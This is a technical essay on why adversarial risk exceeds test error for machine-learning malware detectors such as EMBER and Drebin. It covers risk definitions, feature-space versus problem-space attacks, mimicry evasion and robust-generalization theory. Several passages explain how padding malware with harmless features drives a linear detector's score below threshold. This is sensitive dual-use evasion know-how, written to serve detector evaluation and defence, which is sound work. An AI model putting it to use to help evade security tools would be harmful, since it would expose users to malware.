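# Empirical and Adversarial Risk on Malware Test Sets: Why They Differ and What the Gap Shows About Detector Robustness

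## Test error and adversarial risk for a malware detector

Malware is software that harms whoever runs it, such as ransomware or spyware. Antivirus products used to find it mostly by signature, a pattern that an analyst extracts from a known malicious file. Signatures are tedious to produce, and attackers evade them by encrypting or repacking a file. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* that these weaknesses pushed the field towards machine learning. A learned detector is a statistical model that developers fit to a large collection of files labelled malicious or harmless, and then use to score new files.

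Developers normally test a malware detector on files that they kept out of training. The detector's empirical risk is the share of those files that it gets wrong, which may be only a percent or two for a good detector. Empirical risk measures errors on unaltered files, but a malware author can change a file before sending it out, and sometimes a small change is enough to evade detection. Adversarial risk is the share of files that the detector gets wrong when an adversary may replace each one with the worst version that a given set of rules permits. The risk gap is adversarial risk minus empirical risk.

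### From file to verdict

Static detectors examine a file without running it. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides a dataset of Windows programs and a simple static detector. Its code parses each file and records eight groups of facts, including the file's size, its header fields, the functions it imports, the size and entropy (a measure of randomness) of each section, how often each byte value occurs, and statistics on the readable text inside. The code converts these facts into a feature vector, a list of 2,351 numbers. To represent function names as numbers, a hash function assigns each imported function to one of 1,024 slots, and two different functions can land in the same slot. The classifier, which adds up the outputs of 100 small decision trees, receives only this vector, not the file, and returns a score between 0 and 1.

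Someone has to choose the threshold score above which the detector labels a file malicious. Anderson and Roth found that a threshold of 0.871 flags fewer than 0.1% of the harmless test files and about 93% of the malicious ones. A lower threshold flags just under 1% of the harmless files and more than 98.2% of the malicious ones.

Drebin, a much-studied Android detector, is simpler. Each number in its vector is a 1 or a 0, showing whether the app has a particular feature, such as a request for permission to send text messages or a certain system call in its code. A linear classifier adds up the learned weights of the features that are present. MalConv, a neural network for Windows files, takes the raw bytes as input instead of hand-made features.

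The false positive rate matters a great deal because harmless files far outnumber malicious ones. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, cite an estimate of 80 harmless files on a network for every malicious one. At that ratio, a 1% false positive rate produces almost one false alarm per real piece of malware, and production systems aim for 0.1% at most, preferably 0.001%. Nguyen and colleagues also found a mistake in how earlier researchers had measured detection at a fixed false positive rate. Those researchers chose the threshold that gave the desired rate on the test set, which is impossible in deployment because the threshold has to be set before the files arrive. Using thresholds from a separate validation set, Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier estimates of the detection rate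 could be off by 35% or more in relative terms.

Labeling rules that keep the most disputed files out of the test set also account for part of a low test error. Anderson and Roth took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus products. They counted a file as malicious if more than 40 products flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they call the resulting dataset relatively easy. For the successor dataset, *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) lowered the threshold for malicious files to five products with no known business ties to one another, and excluded files that were neither clearly malicious nor clearly harmless.

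### Empirical and adversarial risk as formulas

Let $z$ be a file, $y$ its true label (1 for malicious, 0 for harmless), and $f(z)$ the detector's classification after thresholding. Developers want to know the population risk, which is the probability that $f(z) \neq y$ for a file drawn at random from all the files the detector will ever scan. Nobody has that whole population, so developers work with samples.

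The first sample is the training set, on which a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average loss. The loss is usually a smooth penalty that is larger for a confident mistake than for a narrow one. Machine learning papers generally call this training average the "empirical risk". Li, Li and colleagues use the term this way. So do Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), and they treat the average over a held-out test set separately, as an estimate of the population risk. But the definition fits any finite sample. From here on, empirical risk means the share of held-out test files that the detector misclassifies. The training average would be a poor measure because a flexible model can push it close to zero by fitting quirks of the files it was trained on.

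For $n$ test files $z_1, \dots, z_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{f(z_i) \neq y_i\}$$

where the term inside the sum equals 1 if the detector is wrong about file $i$ and 0 if it is right. For the adversarial version, let $A(z)$ be the set of allowed changes: all the altered versions of $z$ that the adversary may submit. Then

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{z' \in A(z_i)} \mathbf{1}\{f(z') \neq y_i\}$$

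The maximum equals 1 if even one version in $A(z_i)$ fools the detector, even if the detector would catch a million others. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, object that such a figure doesn't reflect how rare the bad version is. This is a good objection for the disturbances they have in mind, which arise by chance, such as noise in a medical scanner. It has less force for malware, because the attacker chooses the version.

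If $A(z_i)$ includes the unaltered file, the gap cannot be negative. The maximum then covers the case scored in the first formula, so no term in the second sum can be smaller than its counterpart in the first. Suppose instead that an experimenter scores only altered files, and the alteration adds something suspicious to a malicious file the detector had missed, so the detector now catches it. That file adds 1 to the empirical sum and 0 to the adversarial sum, and enough such files would make the gap negative. The set should include the original file because a real attacker can always send it.

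Computing the maximum exactly would mean searching every allowed version, which is rarely feasible for real programs. Experimenters instead run a particular attack and count its successes. Uesato and colleagues stress that this gives only a lower bound on the adversarial risk.

### What counts as a successful alteration

The second formula compares the verdict on the altered file with the label of the original. Other comparisons are possible, and researchers have used them, often without saying so. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature into three definitions. With $c(z)$ for the true label of a file, an altered version $z'$ succeeds

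- under the **error region** definition if $f(z') \neq c(z')$, so that the detector is wrong about the altered file as it now is;
- under the **prediction change** definition if $f(z') \neq f(z)$, so that the verdict has changed, whether or not it was right before;
- under the **corrupted instance** definition if $f(z') \neq c(z)$, so that the verdict on the altered file differs from the true label of the original.

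All of them agree if the detector is right about the original and no allowed change affects the true label. For a photograph with a little invisible noise, the second assumption is usually safe. Programs are more fragile. An Android app has to declare its permissions in a manifest file, for instance, and deleting one that the code uses causes an error when the app runs. A malicious app that no longer works harms nobody, and its true label is arguably now "harmless". Once an alteration can break the malware, the definitions come apart:

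| Case | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected malware; the altered version works and passes as harmless | success | success | success |
| Detected malware; the alteration breaks it, and it passes as harmless | no | success | success |
| Detected malware; the alteration breaks it, and the detector still flags it | success | no | no |
| Malware that the detector missed, submitted unaltered | success | no | success |

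The prediction change and corrupted instance definitions count an attack as successful if the modified file evades the detector, even when the modification has broken the malware and made it useless to the attacker. Careless experiments can inflate adversarial risk by including such files. The error region definition avoids this mistake, but it counts flagging the broken file as an error by the detector. Prediction change also ignores malware that the detector missed from the start, so when no modifications are allowed it gives a risk of zero, while the other definitions give the ordinary error rate.

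Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error region definition. Their main theorem concerns how few bit flips can make any imperfect classifier err on random bit strings. They also show that the choice of definition can matter a lot. For example, a learned rule might output 1 only if 20 particular bits are all 1, while the true rule requires only 4 bits to be 1. By their theorems, an adversary needs about 10 flips on average to change the learned rule's prediction, but at most 5 on average to reach an input that the rule misclassifies. The learned rule therefore looks at least twice as robust when an attack is defined as changing the prediction than when it is defined as reaching an error.

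Applying the error region definition requires knowing the true label of every altered file. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers usually lack these labels, and they adopt the corrupted instance definition, as the formula for $R_{\text{adv}}$ above does. For malware, a reasonable way to make this choice safe is to admit into $A(z)$ only alterations that leave the malicious function intact. Then $c(z') = c(z)$ for every allowed version, and the two definitions coincide. This requires checking that each alteration preserves the function. Li, Li and colleagues note that researchers assume an "oracle" that can tell whether two files do the same thing, and that in practice a human analyst or a sandbox (an isolated machine for running suspicious programs) stands in for it. Analysts and sandboxes can both be wrong about whether the function is intact.

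### When only malware changes

Publishers of harmless software have no reason to want their programs flagged, so it makes sense to let the adversary alter only malicious files. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) defines adversarial risk this way. The sum includes harmless files unchanged and malicious files in the version the attacker would choose. In the notation above, $A(z)$ contains only $z$ when $z$ is harmless.

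The gap then takes a very simple form. Let $\pi$ be the share of malware in the test set and $d$ the detection rate. Harmless files contribute the same errors to both sums and cancel out. So do the malicious files that the detector missed to begin with, because their authors can submit them unchanged. That leaves $\pi d n$ detected malicious files. Each of them counts 0 in the empirical sum, and counts 1 in the adversarial sum if some allowed change gets it past the detector. If this is true of a share $e$ of them, the evasion rate, then

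$$R_{\text{adv}} - R_{\text{emp}} = \pi \times d \times e$$

or, in words, malware share times detection rate times evasion rate. The denominator of $e$ is the malware that the detector caught before the attack. *More Is Never Less* (2026), a study of Android detectors, reports attack success on this basis. A figure that divides by all malicious files would already have the detection rate in it, and multiplying by $d$ again would understate the gap.

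If a test set has 10,000 files, 1,000 of them malicious, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate misses 50 malicious files and flags 90 of the 9,000 harmless ones, for 140 errors, or 1.4%. The baseline detector for EMBER2024 comes close to these rates, with 94.48% detection at 1% false positives. If an attack has an evasion rate of 80%, 760 of the 950 malicious files that the detector had caught get through. The total rises to 900 errors, or 9.0%. The gap is 7.6 percentage points, which is the malicious share of the test set times the detection rate times the evasion rate (0.1 × 0.95 × 0.8). On the malicious files alone, the error rate rises from 5% to 81%.

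The detector still classifies about 91% of the files correctly under attack, but this is weak evidence of robustness because a program that calls every file harmless would be right about 90% of the time, with or without an attacker. That program's risk gap would also be zero, because an adversary cannot evade a detector that catches nothing. The gap is therefore hard to interpret without the empirical risk.

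The overall gap also depends on the proportion of malicious files in the test set, even when the detector's performance is unchanged. Half the files in the EMBER test set are malicious, so the same detection and evasion rates would give a gap of 38 points there. With one malicious file for every 80 harmless ones, the gap would be less than one point. On malware alone, the gap is 76 points whatever the proportion. It is therefore better to report adversarial risk on the malicious files alone and give the false positive rate separately.

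### Feature space and problem space

So far $A(z)$ has been a set of files. Much research uses a set of feature vectors instead, because a list of numbers is far easier to edit than a working program. Feature-space attacks change the vector directly, while problem-space attacks change the file, extract its features again and run the classifier on them.

The two differ because feature extraction has no convenient inverse. Given a picture, one can set any pixel to any value. Given a desired feature vector for a program, there may be no program that has it, or none that still does what the malware is supposed to do. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (2019), a paper by Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues that later appeared in a journal as Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), gives the standard account of what a realistic alteration has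 to satisfy. It lists four constraints:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker must have some way of making the change in the file itself. In the paper's own Android experiments the attacker may only add code, so the original functions stay in place.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered program must still do what the original did, as judged by a set of tests, for example that it gives the same output for the same input.
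- **Plausibility.** The file must look like a normal program to a person who inspects it. This is the hardest constraint to check automatically.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive any cleaning that a defender applies before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Meeting these constraints also changes other features. Suppose an attacker wants to add one feature, a call to a particular system function. The call needs valid parameters, and the program has to import whatever the call depends on, which adds further features to the vector. The paper's term for these is side-effect features. If the original vector is $x$ and the attacker wanted $x + \delta$, the modified file's actual vector is $x + \delta + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the side effect. The side effect can raise or lower the detector's score, and the attacker generally cannot work out $\eta$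 in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack on a file can exist only if a feature-space attack on it also exists. The converse requires a strong extra assumption, that the attacker can turn every permitted feature vector into a valid program. Feature-space risk is therefore an upper limit on problem-space risk, provided the experimenter has found the true maximum loss and the permitted vectors include everything a real program could produce. No working program within the rules can evade a detector that passes a feature-space test meeting these conditions, but a detector that fails may still be difficult or impossible to evade with a real program.

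The coverage condition is easy to violate. An experimenter might cap the attack budget at ten added features, while a real alteration meant to add ten brings in thirty more as side effects. The real file then lies outside the set the experiment searched, so the result no longer sets a limit on the risk from real alterations. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, describe the same problem from the defender's side. Adversarial training uses altered examples as well as ordinary ones, and for malware detectors it mostly takes place in feature space because that takes less computation. They warn that side-effect features can stop the resulting robustness from carrying over to real files.

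### What the public datasets allow

Experimenters need the original files to measure problem-space risk. Many harmless programs are copyrighted, so dataset publishers tend to release feature vectors rather than the files, and vectors alone allow only feature-space attacks. EMBER and EMBER2024 also include file hashes, which researchers with the right access can use to download the originals from VirusTotal. Joyce and colleagues supply code for doing so.

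Harang and Rudd (2020), in *SOREL-20M*, released almost ten million malware files but no harmless ones. They set two header fields to zero in each file so that it cannot run. An experimenter can alter a file and score it again, but cannot run it as supplied to confirm that it still works. Because the collection has no harmless files, a researcher who invents new features can use it to measure a detection rate but not a false positive rate.

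The Drebin collection of Android apps has public feature vectors, according to *Fast & Furious* (2022), and also contains binary samples, according to *Knowledge-Based Dataset for Training PE Malware Detection Models* (2023). Hypercube is a newer set of Android apps. *DRMD* (2025) uses a version of Hypercube that has 159,839 apps and ends in 2023, and it represents each app both by Drebin's features and by a shorter vector of 379 numbers. *More Is Never Less* uses an extended release drawn entirely from Google Play, with nine harmless apps for each malicious one.

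| Dataset | Platform | Dates | Size | What researchers work with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Windows | up to December 2017 | 1.1 million files | feature vectors and hashes |
| EMBER2024 | Windows, Android, Linux, PDF | September 2023 to December 2024 | 3.2 million files | feature vectors and hashes, with code for downloading the files |
| SOREL-20M | Windows | January 2017 to April 2019 | nearly 20 million files | feature vectors, plus 9.9 million disarmed malware files |
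| Drebin | Android | published 2014 | 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious | feature vectors and binary samples |
| Hypercube (extended) | Android | 2021 to 2024 | 224,965 apps | Drebin features, among others |

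## Why adversarial risk can far exceed test error

### Two detectors with the same empirical risk

Suppose that every malicious file in a test set contains a call that encrypts the user's documents, and that no harmless file does. Detector A flags any file that contains the call. Detector B flags any file that contains the call but lacks a harmless marker, such as the icon set of a popular office program. None of the malware in the test set contains the marker, so both detectors classify every test file correctly and have an empirical risk of zero.

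If an adversary can add the marker to any malicious file but change nothing else, detector A still flags all the malware and detector B flags none of it. On malware alone, the adversarial risk is 0% for A and 100% for B, even though every score on the unaltered files is the same for both. A's result depends on what the adversary is allowed to change. If the adversary could also remove the encryption call without breaking the malware, A would fail too.

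A bigger test set of the same kind wouldn't help much. If 1,000 randomly sampled malicious files all lack the marker, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of malicious files in circulation have it. The marker can therefore add little to B's error rate on ordinary malware, but this doesn't limit B's adversarial risk, because the attacker decides how often the marker appears. Empirical risk weights each kind of file by how often it appears, so very rare files contribute almost nothing, however badly the detector does on them. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, point out that a model can therefore generalize well in the ordinary sense and still have adversarial examples, provided their total probability is small.

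Training doesn't favor A over B either, since the two make identical decisions on training files that resemble the test files. It may even favor B if the marker is common in harmless software. Learning algorithms minimize a smooth loss that decreases as correct predictions become more confident, and a detector that lowers the score of every file containing the marker will classify the harmless ones more confidently.

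### How harmless features outweigh malicious ones

Real detectors rarely depend on a single marker. They add up many small pieces of evidence, and an attacker can add many small pieces of counter-evidence. Take a linear detector like Drebin's, with the score

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ is the vector of ones and zeros, $w$ holds the learned weights and $b$ is a constant. The detector flags an app if the score is above zero. Suppose that a malicious app has three suspicious features, with weights 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and that $b$ is −1.0. The app scores 3.0. The detector also has a weight of −0.4 on each of a few hundred features that are slightly more common in harmless apps. If the malicious app has none of these to begin with, adding them has this effect:

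| Harmless features added | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | malicious |
| 4 | 1.4 | malicious |
| 7 | 0.2 | malicious |
| 8 | −0.2 | harmless |

The altered app still has all three suspicious features.

The negative weights can be correct for unaltered apps. If features occur independently within each class, the ideal weight for a feature is the logarithm of an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the feature in a malicious app divided by the odds of finding it in a harmless one. A feature that occurs in a quarter of malicious apps and a third of harmless ones has odds of 1/3 and 1/2. The ratio is 2/3, and its natural logarithm is about −0.4. Eight such features cut the odds that an app is malicious by a factor of about 26. If an attacker adds the eight features, they are no longer evidence about whether the app is malicious, but the detector still subtracts 3.2 points.

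One can compute the adversarial risk exactly for a linear detector under an additive attack on the feature vector. An adversary with a budget of $k$ features lowers the score most by adding the $k$ absent features with the most negative weights. The detector withstands the attack on a file only if the file's original score exceeds the absolute value of the sum of those weights. Li and colleagues describe an attack on linear detectors that also chooses features by their weights.

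The contributions of added features can also accumulate in neural networks, even though these are not linear. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the features. In a common design, it passes the sum on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, and later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier ones. As long as an alteration doesn't switch any unit on or off, the network's score is a linear function of the features, with the gradient as its weights, and the contributions add up as in the table. When a unit switches, the effective weights change and the attacker has to compute the gradient again. A network could in principle learn to ignore harmless features whenever an encryption call is present, as detector A does. But the ordinary training loss does little to encourage this if the training set contains no malware padded with harmless features. Monotone detectors,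 a type that *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) builds on, prevent the problem because adding features can never lower their score.

### Feature vulnerability and learning vulnerability

Detector B has an obvious remedy. Its developers could add the marker to some malicious training files and train it again, and it would learn to ignore the marker. Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, asked when retraining of this kind can work. Let $E(f)$ be the error of a classifier $f$ on unaltered data and $E_a(f)$ its error after an attack $a$ has altered the data. Let $f^*$ be the best possible classifier for the unaltered data and $f'$ the best possible one for the altered data. The attack raises the error of $f^*$ from $E(f^*)$ to $E_a(f^*)$. Maiorca and colleagues split this rise into a learning vulnerability $L$ and a feature vulnerability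 $F$:

$$L = E_a(f^*) - E_a(f'), \qquad F = E_a(f') - E(f^*)$$

When the two are added, $E_a(f')$ cancels and the whole rise is left.

Learning vulnerability is the error on altered files that a better classifier, using the same features, would avoid. It arises when altered malware lands in a part of the feature space with little or no training data. An ideal classifier for the unaltered data can label such a region either way without increasing its error on that data, so $f^*$ may well mislabel the altered malware there. Maiorca and colleagues call this blind-spot evasion, and retraining should fix it.

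Feature vulnerability is the extra error that remains even for the best classifier of the altered data. It arises when altered malware has the same feature vectors as harmless files, which Maiorca and colleagues call mimicry evasion. No learning algorithm can separate two files with identical vectors, so reducing this error requires new features.

Detector B's failure is entirely learning vulnerability, because retraining can turn B into A and bring the error on the altered files back to zero. If the detector uses only the office icons and the encryption call, and the adversary may also remove the call, then the altered malware looks just like a harmless program with the icons. Suppose malware makes up 10% of the files and harmless programs with the icons outnumber it. The best any classifier can do is let all the malware through, and the resulting 10% error is entirely feature vulnerability.

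To measure feature vulnerability, Maiorca and colleagues use the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which expresses how far two probability distributions overlap:

$$BC = \int \sqrt{p_b(x)\, p_m(x)}\; dx$$

Here $p_b$ is the distribution of feature vectors for harmless files and $p_m$ the one for malware. The coefficient is 0 if the two distributions never overlap and 1 if they are identical. Half of it is an upper bound on the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier can reach. Maiorca and colleagues define the mimicry parameter as half the change in the coefficient from before the attack to after it, so it can't exceed 0.5.

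Their experiment used 6,635 Adobe Flash files, 2,209 of them malicious. Flash was once a common carrier of malware on the web. They built a static detector that counts elements of a file's structure and calls to system functions, kept 50 of these counts as features, and capped each at 10. They trained on half the files, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over five random splits. On unaltered files, the best classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It detected more than 98% of the malware at a 2% false positive rate, but only a little over 80% at 1%.

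The attack modified feature vectors and could only add content. Against support vector machines, which separate the two classes with a single boundary, the simulated attacker had complete knowledge of the trained model. With the threshold set at a 5% false positive rate, 100 additions reduced these classifiers' detection rate to zero. The random forest still detected 40%, but this is weak evidence of its robustness. A random forest has no gradient to follow, so the experimenters prepared the attack against a support vector machine and transferred it to the forest. They warn that a stronger attack aimed at the forest itself might well succeed.

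Then they tried the remedy. To each training set they added 3,000 altered vectors, made from 1,000 malicious files with 50, 100 and 150 additions each, and trained again. Robustness barely improved. The mimicry parameter, meanwhile, was higher for attacks on the retrained support vector machine than for attacks on the original:

| Additions | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
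| 50 | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.131 |

Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the features. Retraining closed off the easier ways of evading the detector, and the new attacks moved the malware closer to harmless files. They explain that none of the 50 features is much more frequent in malware than in harmless files, so an attacker could dilute any of them.

The direction of these numbers supports the paper's argument, but even the highest value is only about a quarter of the maximum, which is too small to show that altered malware had become indistinguishable from harmless files. The calculation also assumes that both classes are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, so only the distance between their averages counts. The mimicry parameter is a difference between two upper bounds, which is not itself a bound on anything. The paper's account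 of retraining is also in some tension with its argument. Retraining on the altered malware hardly affected accuracy on ordinary files, and the paper explains this by saying that the altered files were still "considerably different" from harmless ones. If that is right, a better learning algorithm might have caught more of them, and part of what looks like feature vulnerability is learning vulnerability that one round of retraining didn't remove.

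The feature-space result seems achievable with real files. For a 2020 version of the study, Maiorca, Demontis and colleagues added content that never executes to several malicious Flash files, compared each file's behavior in a sandbox before and after, and found no differences. Their automatic method covers the features based on function calls, which are the majority, but not the structural ones.

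The decomposition also holds the attack fixed, although an attacker can respond to a retrained detector. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, uses a theorem that allows for this. In the theorem, the adversary moves each data point by up to a fixed distance, and the defender then picks the best classifier for the moved data. The highest error the adversary can force this way equals the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can achieve. Frank's theorem applies to vectors of real numbers and lets both classes move, so the equality doesn't carry over directly to programs. But for any set of allowed changes, the Bayes error under one particular attack can't exceed the lowest achievable adversarial risk. An experiment with a single attack may therefore understate how much of the adversarial risk is unavoidable for any classifier.

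### When small errors lie close to everything

Detector B's errors had no weight in the test data. The risk gap can also be large when errors do show up in testing, at a rate of a percent or so, but lie within a few changes of almost every input. Diochnos and colleagues proved that this always happens when the inputs are strings of $n$ random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. For any classifier that is wrong on 1% of these strings, an adversary who may flip about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits can raise the error to 50%, and one who may flip about $2.34\sqrt{n}$ bits can raise it to 99%. With 10,000 bits, that is 117 and 234 flips. These constants hold for large $n$. The bounds they prove for every $n$ are somewhat weaker, at $1.52\sqrt{n}$ and $3.04\sqrt{n}$.

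A string of 10,000 random bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of only 50. Suppose the classifier's errors are the 1% of strings with the fewest ones, those with fewer than about 4,884. An adversary can then turn a typical string into an error by flipping only about 116 ones to zeros. A theorem from the 1960s about the geometry of bit strings implies that any other set of errors of the same size has at least as many strings within 116 flips of it, so this arrangement is the hardest for an adversary to reach.

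For large $n$, the number of flips that raises the error from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ is at most about

$$r \approx \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu') - \Phi^{-1}(\mu)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. By this formula, cutting the error from 1% to one in a million, a ten-thousandfold improvement, only raises the number of flips for a 50% error from about 117 to about 238. Under the error region definition, which the theorem uses, a classifier with no errors at all would have no adversarial risk.

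Malware features don't behave like fair coin flips. Most apps lack most features, for example. This skew alone would not protect a detector. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the result to any distribution with independent coordinates, whatever the probabilities, though with worse constants. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives polynomial-time attacks that find the nearby errors for such distributions, so a defender can't count on the search being too slow.

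The assumption that features are independent is a bigger obstacle. A program that calls a function must usually import it, and apps built with the same toolkit share hundreds of features. Suppose that 10,000 features came in 100 groups of 100, with all the features in a group always present or absent together. There would then be only 100 independent coin flips, and the theorem would guarantee an error within about 12 groups of a typical input. That is about 1,200 features, ten times as many as before. An attacker might find an error with fewer changes by altering only some of the features in a group, which would produce a vector that never occurs naturally. The theorem does not cover such vectors, and detector B made its errors on them.

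The direction of the changes matters even more. In the theorem, the adversary can turn ones into zeros as well as zeros into ones, but many malware attacks can only add ones. If the classifier is wrong on the 1% of strings with the fewest ones, as in the earlier example, such an attack can't move a string into that region from outside, and the adversarial risk stays at 1% however large the budget. If the errors are instead the 1% of strings with the most ones, about 116 additions are enough for a typical string to reach them. Under additive attacks, adversarial risk therefore depends on whether the errors lie in the direction the attacker can move, as well as on how many errors there are.

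The theorem also counts every kind of error, including harmless programs that the detector wrongly flags and broken malware that it still flags. A malware author gains nothing by reaching either. For the theorem to apply to evasion, most detected malware would need to have enough missed malware nearby, and the changes needed to reach it would have to keep the program working.

Schmidt and colleagues raise a more general objection to limits that apply to every classifier. A closely related result about images also applies to human vision, yet people easily recognize most of the altered images that fool neural networks, so the result can't explain why the networks do so much worse. The same could be said for malware, since a few office icons would not fool a skilled analyst. Diochnos and colleagues say that their bounds don't cover the distributions that produce images, voices or other practically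 interesting data. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), which obtains sharper bounds of the same type, also doesn't rule out robust classifiers for particular distributions. For malware, the theorem is best taken as a reason not to infer robustness from a low error rate, but it doesn't prove that a detector's risk gap must be large.

### Why robustness may not carry over from training files

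The risk gap compares ordinary and adversarial errors on the same files, but robustness can also drop from one set of files to another. A detector may withstand attacks on its training files and fail under the same attacks on new files, even though its ordinary accuracy carries over well. Researchers call this a failure of robust generalization.

In an example from image recognition, Schmidt and colleagues used adversarial training on a neural network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The network learned to classify the training images correctly even under attack. On new images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and only 47% with one. On MNIST, a simpler collection of handwritten digits, accuracy under attack was about 90%, close to the training figure.

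To explain the difference, they studied artificial data for which they could prove how many training examples a classifier needs. In their main model, each example is a list of $d$ numbers. The average is $+\theta$ for one class and $-\theta$ for the other, with random noise on every number. The adversary may shift each number by up to $\varepsilon$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ withstands this on an example $x$ with label $y$ (here +1 or −1) only if

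$$y\,(w \cdot x) > \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

The right-hand side is the most that the adversary can take off the score, by moving every number in the harmful direction.

A hypothetical example illustrates how this separates accuracy from robustness. Each example in a dataset has 10,000 numbers, each averaging 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 4. A classifier uses a single training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. Most of each weight is noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier multiplies the weights by a new example's numbers and adds up the 10,000 products. Scores in the positive class average about 10,000 with a standard deviation of roughly 1,650, so the classifier makes almost no mistakes.

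Under attack the noise doesn't cancel, because the adversary chooses the direction of each shift based on the sign of its weight. The absolute values of the weights add up to about 33,000, so an adversary who can move each number by 0.5 can lower the score by about 16,500, and nearly every example is misclassified. With ten training examples instead of one, averaging reduces the noise in the weights. The adversary can then lower the score by at most about 6,500, and nearly every example is still classified correctly.

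Schmidt and colleagues prove that low error under attack can require more training examples than low ordinary error, that the difference grows with the number of dimensions $d$, and that no learning algorithm can avoid it. If the noise has a standard deviation of about $d^{1/4}$, one example is enough for an ordinary error of 1%. Up to constant factors, $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are enough for low error under attack, but with fewer than $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, every learning algorithm has an expected error under attack close to 50%. The proof uses one shift per class that works against every learning algorithm, so an attacker in this model doesn't need to know which classifier the defender trained.

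The same distinction applies to the linear malware detector above, where some negative weights reflect real differences between harmless and malicious apps and others are flukes of the training sample. The flukes may reduce accuracy only slightly, but an attacker can pick out the most negative weights of either kind. More training data will shrink the fluke weights and leave those that reflect real differences in place.

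The exact rates probably don't carry over to malware, because an attacker who adds a few features makes a few large changes rather than a tiny change to every number. This difference matters because Schmidt and colleagues found that robustness doesn't require many extra examples for every type of data. In their second model, every number is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. But if the classifier first rounds each number back to +1 or −1, any shift smaller than 1 disappears, and one example is enough for both accuracy and robustness. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to an MNIST network greatly reduced the amount of data it needed to be robust. Drebin's features are also binary, but rounding doesn't protect them because the attacker changes a 0 all the way to a 1.

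*Does Order Matter* (2026) calls robust generalization a persistent challenge. *Robust Alignment* (2026) finds that in the model with Gaussian noise, on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ extra unlabeled examples can make up the shortfall. This would be useful for malware detection, where files are plentiful but reliable labels are scarce. Longer training can make robust generalization worse. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the error under attack on CIFAR-10's training images kept falling while robustness on the test images peaked and then declined, more severely when the adversary could make larger changes.

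Other researchers have instead proved that adversarial risk on new data can't be much higher than on the training data. *S2O* (2026) uses a bound for neural networks that tightens with more training examples and loosens as the allowed changes get larger. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) covers weighted votes among many classifiers. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the error on new data to the error on the sample plus a penalty, which grows as the learned voting weights move away from weights chosen beforehand. To use these bounds, the paper replaces the worst alteration with random ones. Its averaged adversarial risk is the probability that a single randomly drawn alteration causes an error, and its averaged-max risk is the probability that at least one of $n$ random draws does.

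Both figures can be far below the adversarial risk. Suppose an attacker could add any of 1,000 harmless features to malware, and one of them is detector B's marker. Adding one at random evades B 0.1% of the time. If an experimenter tries 100 random additions per file, at least one succeeds for about 9.5% of the files. The adversarial risk on malware is still 100%. Viallard and colleagues acknowledge that the averaged figure is optimistic, and prove that it falls short of the adversarial risk by no more than the statistical distance between the random alterations and the worst ones. Such a guarantee is therefore informative about attackers only if the random alterations resemble real attacks.

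Adversarial training of malware detectors has a similar weakness, according to *Phantomware* (2026), which proposes another way of generating extra training files. A small malware collection limits the variety of altered examples, and the detector learns the patterns of the particular attacks that produced them. This may also explain why retraining was disappointing in the Flash study. All 3,000 extra examples in each training set came from the same 1,000 malicious files and one attack method, so the retrained classifiers may have lacked varied examples as well as better features. Repeating the retraining with many more files and several kinds of attack could help distinguish the two explanations. If evasion stayed as easy, the features would be the more likely cause.

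## Estimating adversarial risk from a fixed test set

### From test files to a curve

To estimate adversarial risk, an experimenter fixes the test files, the trained detector's parameters and its detection threshold before running the first attack. The threshold should be set using harmless files outside the test set. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) sets its thresholds this way for false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Lowering the threshold after seeing the attacks would catch more altered malware but also flag more harmless files, so the result would describe a different detector.

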